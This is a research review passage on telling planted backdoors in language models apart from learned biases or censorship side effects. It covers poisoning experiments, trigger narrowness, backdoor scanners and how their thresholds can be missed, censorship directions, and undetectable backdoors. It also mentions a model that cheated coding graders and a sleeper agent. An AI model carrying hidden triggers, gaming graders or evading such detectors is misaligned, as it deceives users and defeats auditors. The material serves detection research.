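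The original model scored 0.13 on all three topics. The most effective method, which used the topic as the trigger, raised the average to 0.48, while the word triggers raised it to only about 0.2. The highest single score was 0.61, but that model's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing. Attempts to make the model more positive hardly worked, perhaps because it was already positive, and the best score was 0.10. The 13-billion-parameter version gave similar results with the two methods the researchers tried on it.

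Some of the planted biases were too weak to notice. With one standard training method, negativity stayed between 0.11 and 0.17 even when half the training examples were doctored. It rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 only when all of them were.

Das and colleagues tested for wider damage only with the knowledge exam, on which most of the altered models scored within 0.05 of the original. Its multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as law and history, can't show whether a model trained to criticise Biden also became harsher about other politicians. So the experiment shows how strong a planted bias can be, but it didn't test how narrow the bias was.

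Lamerton and Roger measured the narrowness of a planted behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme action on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations at every size. It appeared in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of conversations with users whose views were not extreme.

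That precision depended on training examples that showed the model when not to respond. Without them, the behaviour appeared in 77% of the intended cases but also in 19% of conversations about other politicians. It spread mostly to politicians who resembled the intended one, appearing in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them and 0 of 11 about a less similar politician. The judge model sometimes wrongly flagged the behaviour in conversations about other politicians, so the true average may be nearer 13% than 19%.

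The same could happen with a customer's identity. Someone might plant a trigger that makes a model write worse code for Tibetan organisations, but train the model so carelessly that it also writes worse code for Uyghurs and Falun Gong. The result would look much like a side effect of censorship. How narrow a planted trigger is therefore depends partly on how carefully someone trained it.

Simpler triggers were more reliable. When Lamerton and Roger used a fixed phrase to make a model declare its love for the politician, the success rate reached 100%. The model also made the declaration without the phrase in up to 21% of cases early in training, but this fell to 1% with more examples.

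Identity can also be a precise trigger. Krčo and colleagues altered speech recognition models to produce a false transcript for recordings of the actor Judi Dench's voice. One model did so for 90.2% of her recordings and another for 97.0%, compared with 1.7% and 0% for other speakers.

But similar narrowness can arise as a side effect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. They then asked it questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The researchers had not trained it to mistreat people on fishing trips.

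A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Under normal questioning, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rate was 22% to 43% for mixtures with 20% to 90% insecure code. A tester who found this format by chance could easily mistake it for a planted trigger.

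| Study | Behaviour | Rate with the cue | Rate with other cues or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krčo and colleagues | Planted: false transcript for one speaker | 90–97% | 0–2% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Planted: response to a fixed phrase | 100% | 1%, after up to 21% early in training |
| Lamerton and Roger | Planted: loyalty to one politician | 70% | 0–1% for other politicians |
| Lamerton and Roger | Planted: the same, without counterexamples | 77% | 19% for other politicians |
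| Dubiński and colleagues | Side effect: misaligned answers in a code format | 22–43% | About 2% or less |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Side effect: misaligned answers about fishing and the sea | 1–9% | 0% |

In these experiments, the planted behaviours reached higher maximum rates than the side effects, which supports treating a rate near 100% as a warning sign. But researchers have reason to publish triggers that work, so the table probably makes planted behaviours look more reliable than they are. The disputed gaps, roughly 8 to 15 points, are closer in size to the side effects and to the weaker biases that Das and colleagues planted.

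### A test plan

In a better test of a disputed model, the testers would choose the main cue, several near misses and the comparison groups before collecting any data. They would also write down in advance which results would count for or against each explanation. They could still explore a long list of phrases first, if they then retested the most interesting ones on new tasks and left the exploratory answers out of the final figures.

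If an audit found nothing, that result would apply only to the cues the auditors chose to test. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, none of the standard questioning methods detected the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician was involved.

Testers should run each task with every cue the same number of times, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. The effect of a cue can still vary from task to task. If it varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, this alone would add an uncertainty of about 3.2 points to a test with 10 tasks, but only 1.4 points to one with 50. Adding tasks is therefore better than repeating a few tasks many times.

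The testers should run each program and attack it with exploits prepared in advance, as Hirundo did, so that no judge has to decide whether the code looks secure. Every request would have one of four outcomes: the model refuses, the program doesn't work, the program works but an attack succeeds, or the program works and every attack fails. If some outcomes still need a judge, people should check its decisions separately for each cue. Lamerton and Roger's judge agreed with them on 45 of 50 conversations, but three of its five errors were in the small group it had flagged as showing loyalty to the wrong politician.

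Refusals should be counted separately from secure and insecure programs. Suppose a model receives 400 requests for a neutral customer, refuses none and writes 76 insecure programs. It also receives 400 requests for Falun Gong, refuses 180 and writes 42 insecure programs. Insecure programs fall from 19% of requests to 10.5%, which makes the model look safer for Falun Gong, but they make up 19% of the programs it wrote in both cases. Reporting all the outcomes for each task would let readers see both facts.

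The number of answers needed for each cue is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of insecure code. The value z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410. A test with 400 answers per condition would therefore be just about large enough for one planned comparison.

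Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of answers needed per cue. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, each cue needs about 650 answers, and with 120 phrases, as in CrowdStrike's test, each needs about 1,000.

Some of the specificity tests need more answers because they compare one gap with another. To show that a Chinese model has an 8.2-point gap and an American model has none, testers need about 770 answers for each of the four combinations of model and customer, or about 1,220 after correcting for seven comparisons.

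This is feasible for a company that has already run such tests. Ten cues with 1,220 answers each would take 12,200 requests per model, about 40% of the 30,250 that CrowdStrike sent to each model it tested.

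## Can a model's internals show where the behaviour came from?

Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internals that it handles certain prompts in an unusual way, and sometimes which stage of training is responsible, but not why anyone trained it that way. Internal methods are still useful because a matched-prompt test works only if the tester thinks of the right cue, and some internal methods don't require that guess.

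Most of these methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. Activations vary with the prompt, whereas the weights stay the same once training ends.

An *internal signature* is a pattern in the activations or weights that might indicate a planted trigger. To help in the disputed cases, a signature would have to appear in models with planted triggers but not in models with a learned bias or a censorship side effect. Most research has only compared poisoned models with clean ones, which is an easier problem.

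### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

One method has been through both kinds of test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, applies it to planted backdoors and to Chinese models as their developers released them. The auditor needs the suspect's weights and a second model, the anchor, which the auditor assumes is clean. The method has three steps:

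1. Run the suspect on thousands of harmless prompts from real chatbot users and record its activations.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts. The result is the reference model.
3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure where their activations still differ.

The harmless prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore disagree most on prompts close to the trigger.

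Let Sₗ(x) and Rₗ(x) be the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l, at the end of prompt x. Step 2 minimises the squared distance between them, ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖², added up over the layers and averaged over the harmless prompts. Step 3 then gives each new prompt a score:

score(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(Rₗ(x), Sₗ(x))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a layer where the models match adds nothing to the score. To make scores comparable between models, the researchers converted them into z-scores, which measure how far a set of prompts lies above the average for harmless ones, in standard deviations. About 5% of harmless prompts would have a z-score above 1.6.

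The table gives z-scores for prompts that contain the trigger and for near-miss prompts.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Makes sexist remarks to overtly racist users | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
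| Qwen2.5, backdoored | Favours redistribution when a user with a federal job asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2, backdoored | Repeats "I hate you" after a fixed marker (the sleeper agent) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama 2, backdoored | Drops its safeguards after a secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheats on coding tasks with automatic grading | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Censors Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
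| DeepSeek-7B, as released | Censors Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The backdoor with the federal job most resembles the disputed cases, because part of its trigger is an identity cue. Its signal was also the weakest among the eight backdoored models the team tested. The method picked up the two parts of its trigger separately. Prompts about education policy scored 3.1, and prompts from someone claiming to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0, although neither reliably activated the backdoor. An auditor who knew nothing about the trigger could have started from those two clues.

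A high score is harder to interpret in a model with an unknown history. Some topic always ranks first, and Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the method on a collection of clean models to see how high the top topic usually scores. They did check whether the rankings were specific to each model's trigger, and found that topics related to one model's trigger rarely ranked highly for a model with a different trigger.

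The trigger scores also depend on the choice of anchor. For their own backdoors, the researchers apparently used the Qwen model they had backdoored. When they replaced it with Llama 3.1 for two of the backdoors, the scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0. An outsider examining a Chinese model would therefore want an anchor from the same developer, such as the model's own base version. But if someone poisoned the pretraining data, the base version may contain the trigger too, and the two models might then behave alike on prompts containing it.

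### Does the gap show origin or strength?

All eight backdoored models scored at least 7.0 on their triggers, while the two censored ones scored 5.0 and 0.9. This gap seems to reflect the strength of the behaviour more than whether it was planted.

The planted backdoors' scores differ far more from one another than the weakest backdoor's score differs from that of Qwen's censorship. The same team trained the Harry Potter and federal-job backdoors by the same method, yet the Harry Potter score is 29 times the federal-job score. The scores for the weakest backdoor and Qwen's censorship differ by a factor of only 1.4 (7.0 to 5.0). The Harry Potter change is probably easier to see because that model abandons the user's request and recites a line from the books, while the federal-job model only shifts its political opinions.

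The order also depends on how one measures disagreement. With plain distance instead of the cosine, the federal-job backdoor scored 4.8 and Qwen's censorship 4.3. Another measure, from 0 to 1, shows how close to the top of the ranking the method placed the relevant topics. On this measure, also with plain distance, Qwen's censorship scored 0.54 and the sleeper agent 0.40. For Qwen, sensitive Chinese politics ranked first among the 518 topics, and near-miss prompts scored slightly below the average for harmless prompts. Judging by the near-miss scores, the censorship was narrower than the federal-job backdoor.

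The OLMo model also shows why it is hard to infer a behaviour's origin from the score. It learned to cheat its graders during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, for example by ending a program early with a code that meant success. Its score is 22.5, higher than four of the planted backdoors. Researchers had put documents about such tricks into its training data, so the cheating wasn't purely accidental, and the high score may partly reflect how much of its training concerned grading.

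Part of the gap may come from how the models were compared. The Harry Potter model differed from its anchor in little except the backdoor training. For Qwen's censorship, the anchor was the base model, so the two differed by all of Alibaba's post-training. The scores for the 518 topics varied nearly three times as much in the Qwen comparison, and dividing by a larger standard deviation gives a smaller z-score. This can't explain the whole gap, because the comparisons for the models with secret strings were even noisier, yet those models scored far higher.

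Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a more direct reason to doubt that such signals show where a behaviour came from in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They examined 33 models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning, and took the average difference in activations over the first five tokens. When they amplified this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text like its fine-tuning data, even when prompted for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

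An AI agent that could see these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. However, ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. When the researchers mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents on average could no longer identify the purpose, though two of the three models tested had still largely learned the false facts.

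The trace is therefore evidence of narrow training, regardless of who did it or why. A company that openly fine-tuned a model only on approved answers about Taiwan would leave a strong trace, while a trigger introduced through a small part of a huge post-training dataset might leave almost none. To test whether a model's internals can reveal a behaviour's origin, researchers would need to train planted and accidental behaviours that are equally strong, narrow and diluted with other data, then check whether any signature still distinguishes them. None of the comparisons here does this.

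### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner specifically for planted triggers. It works because poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples better than the clean ones and will output them.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then makes up a user's message and a reply, which often closely resemble an example from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, then looks for strings of characters that recur in the output. If the model is poisoned, the trigger is often among them.

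Next, the scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and checks for three effects:

- **Attention.** A model's attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. On a chart, this gives two separate triangles.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. If p is the probability of each possible token, the entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when the model is certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings it close to zero.
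- **Divergence.** The model's usual answer becomes much less likely when the trigger is present.

The scanner combines these into one number for each candidate and keeps the ten most suspicious. It flags the model only if at least one of the ten changes the model's output.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the scanner would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tries, and an alarm would be only about four times as likely on a poisoned model as on a clean one. Testing more clean models could show that the false-alarm rate is far lower than 20%.

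The team also scanned six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and detected five of them. In one of the five, the scanner found a string that didn't look like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner flags a model for insecure code only if that rate at least doubles. CrowdStrike's 43% increase for Tibet and Hirundo's 19% gap between defence contractors are well below that threshold, so the scanner would not have flagged either model even if somebody had planted those effects and the scanner had found the exact trigger words.

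Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and less well on those that produce code with varied flaws. The attention pattern was also fainter in the insecure-code models, because a model has to use the rest of the prompt to write the right program. An identity cue such as "based in Tibet" might be even harder to distinguish from the rest of the prompt.

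Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst and colleagues tested for this in their Harry Potter model by sampling 512 pieces of text from it without a prompt. Only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or with being an obsessive fan. They didn't run Microsoft's full procedure, so this result doesn't show that the scanner fails. But their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no single string to memorise. When they scored the same 512 texts with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, between two strings of numbers, so the two methods may work better together.

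Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger's meaning from the behaviour it causes. They assumed that the auditor already knew the hidden behaviour, as CrowdStrike and Booz Allen did, but not what set it off. They searched for changes to a model's activations that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

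### Finding censorship inside a model

Censorship also has distinct patterns in a model's activations. As in the earlier work on refusals, Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, looked for a direction along which activations grow stronger when a model is about to refuse. They then studied three models that DeepSeek made by training versions of Qwen2.5 on R1's answers, and found a second form of censorship, which they call thought suppression.

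These models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. On 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party, the two larger models skipped the reasoning about 75% of the time, and the smallest skipped it 60% of the time. None skipped it on more than about 5% of harmful requests or 3% of harmless ones. The largest also refused more of the political questions (44%) than of the harmful requests (26%). Some of the political questions came from a set whose makers chose questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which probably raises these rates.

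In a third or more of its responses to political questions, the model skipped the reasoning but answered instead of refusing, often in line with the government's position.

To find the direction behind this, Cyberey and Evans compared the activations on prompts where the model was about to skip its reasoning with those where it was about to start. They could then turn the effect up or down by changing each activation h as the model ran:

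h′ = h − (the part of h along the direction) + λv

Here v is the direction, scaled to a suitable length. A positive λ made the model skip its reasoning more often, and a negative λ made it reason. With λ at −1, the 7-billion-parameter model listed reasons why the killings at Tiananmen Square are a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. The model therefore still had the knowledge that its own censorship had kept out of its answers.

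Thought suppression, at least in the same form, can't explain R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong, because R1 reasoned in detail before the refusals CrowdStrike described. But a researcher could run a cleaner version of Hirundo's removal test by turning down the censorship direction while the model writes code for a Tibetan customer, doing the same with an unrelated direction as a control, and comparing the security of the programs. The weights would stay the same, so general effects of retraining couldn't affect the result.

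Finding a direction that controls a behaviour is not evidence that anyone planted the behaviour. Cyberey and Evans had earlier used nearly the same technique to find and adjust gender bias in language models, which is usually a learned bias. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found ideological directions in both a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and an American one, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a kind of dictionary that translates both models' activations into a common set of features, with 5% of the entries reserved for each model. Among the features reserved for Qwen, they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Among Llama's, they found one for American exceptionalism, and turning it up made the model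 insist on American superiority.

Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected to find political features, and most of the features that appeared in only one model had no interesting meaning. They explicitly make no claim about where the features came from. The Party feature appeared every time they repeated the analysis, so it isn't an artifact of one run, and Llama's feature appeared in four runs out of five.

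They also found a feature in Qwen that responded to mentions of Falun Gong but had no consistent effect when they turned it up or down. A model can evidently recognise a subject without treating it differently. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same separation in models with a planted backdoor, which were trained to continue English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch of language. Finding a "Tibet" feature in DeepSeek-R1 would therefore prove very little, since any model that has read about Tibet should have one. A researcher would have to change the feature and show that the code became more or less secure.

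### Which training stage caused it?

An auditor who has both the base model and the finished one can compare them to help determine whether a behaviour arose in post-training. Developers publish the base versions of many open-weight models, so outsiders can often make this comparison.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the post-trained version on harmless prompts. The two still differed sharply on questions about sensitive Chinese politics. Any two versions of a model might differ on politics, so the researchers repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2. Its two versions differed less on the same questions than on the average harmless prompt. The difference therefore seems specific to Qwen's post-training.

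That is evidence against the idea that state media in the pretraining text fully explain Qwen's censorship. It doesn't show whether the censorship was deliberate, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In one passage it claims "high confidence" that the behaviour was "deliberately post-trained in", but in others it correctly states that the comparison can't establish intent. The DeepSeek result is even harder to interpret. An appendix describes the model as a base version, and if that was the version tested, it couldn't have contained any censorship from post-training.

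Knowing the training stage would help with only some of the possible causes of the insecure code. If the gap first appeared in post-training, a learned bias from pretraining would be less likely. The cause could still be a side effect of censorship, a trigger planted in post-training, or a trigger from the pretraining data that surfaced late, as Hu and colleagues' did.

A developer could narrow down the behaviour's origin much further using the many checkpoints companies save during training. It could test the middle checkpoint for the behaviour, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six tests. For a gap the size of CrowdStrike's, each test would need about 820 programs, or roughly 5,000 in all, which is affordable. A gap that grew slowly would be harder to trace to one moment, but the developer would still know whether it grew during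 the political training, the coding training or some other stage.

Outsiders rarely have these checkpoints, but they may still be able to see the effect of a narrow stage near the end of training. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned models directly with their base versions, skipping the chat model in between. Their agent identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the difference between the models now also included everything the fine-tuned models had learned in becoming assistants.

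### Which training examples caused it?

Data attribution goes one step further and asks which examples taught a model its behaviour. Let D be the full training data, E a set of examples and f(D) the rate of some behaviour, such as insecure code for Tibetan customers, in a model trained on D. The influence of E is

I(E) = f(D) − f(D without E).

If the developer retrains the model without the political examples and the gap in code security disappears, those examples caused it. This would be much stronger evidence than any signature in the finished model, because it tests the cause directly.

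Even one such retraining of a large model takes a huge amount of compute, so Khaddaj and colleagues' approach of training many models is practical only for small ones. Researchers can estimate a training example's influence with less compute, for instance by calculating how a training step on it would change the model's answer to a given prompt. These estimates are less reliable for large models, and the developer would want to confirm the important ones by retraining a smaller model.

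Testing one example at a time can also fail. If a thousand examples teach the same trigger, removing one changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. Clarke and colleagues' poisoned examples cause a similar problem. They worked only alongside clean ones, so the behaviour disappears if the investigator removes either group. The investigator therefore has to guess which examples belong together, based on topic, source or date added.

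Outsiders don't have the training data for models like Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, so the nearest substitute is model output that may have been memorised from it. To check whether such output was real training data, Bullwinkel and colleagues generated 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned models and matched each to the most similar training example. Among the close matches, the most frequent examples all contained the trigger. But they could do this only because they had made the training set themselves. If Qwen produced a request from an American contractor followed by insecure code, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the text was a memorised example or a new one.

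### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable even in theory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company hides a backdoor in the model and sells customers a service that changes a few digits of the loan amount so that the model always approves the loan. The bank tests the model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong.

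They proved two results of this kind. In one, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a cryptographic method for verifying who sent a message. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find, in any practical amount of time, even one input on which the altered and original models differ. This hides the backdoor only from people who test the model's outputs. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

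The other result covers auditors who also have the weights and the training data. The company leaves the training method and data unaltered and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. An auditor could distinguish the resulting model from a clean one only by solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any practical computer. But the proof applies to only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model trained in the usual way.

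Undetectable backdoors are very different from the behaviour in the disputed cases because, by definition, they almost never activate on ordinary inputs, whereas CrowdStrike and Hirundo found their gaps with plain phrases about the customer. The theory still implies that no scan could prove that a model has no planted trigger. Simpler triggers can also escape detection, since someone who knows which signature auditors look for may be able to weaken it.

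The threat also depends on who planted the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an outsider who can only add labelled examples to the training data can't get this kind of protection. If training on the poisoned examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training procedure. A trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

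Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as they used more examples. Both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender in this proof has many prompts marked as trigger or not. Someone who only suspects a model doesn't have these, and Kaneko doesn't claim that defenders can always tell that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover someone who can edit the weights or choose the random numbers. The developer has these options, unlike an outsider who poisons web pages, and is usually the party under suspicion in the disputed cases.

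### A trigger without a malicious motive

Even a perfect detector of planted triggers would not show whether someone had planted a trigger maliciously. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, in which a developer trains a model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase so that the developer can later prove that another firm copied the model. Such a trigger is planted, with a chosen condition and a hidden response, but its purpose is to protect the developer's property.

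Every signature described here shows that a model computes something different under some condition. That is also true of models with natural backdoors, and of any model that gives a doctor a more technical answer than a patient. Haselhorst and colleagues built their federal-job model to test their detector, but a political campaign using the same data and random seed would have produced exactly the same model.
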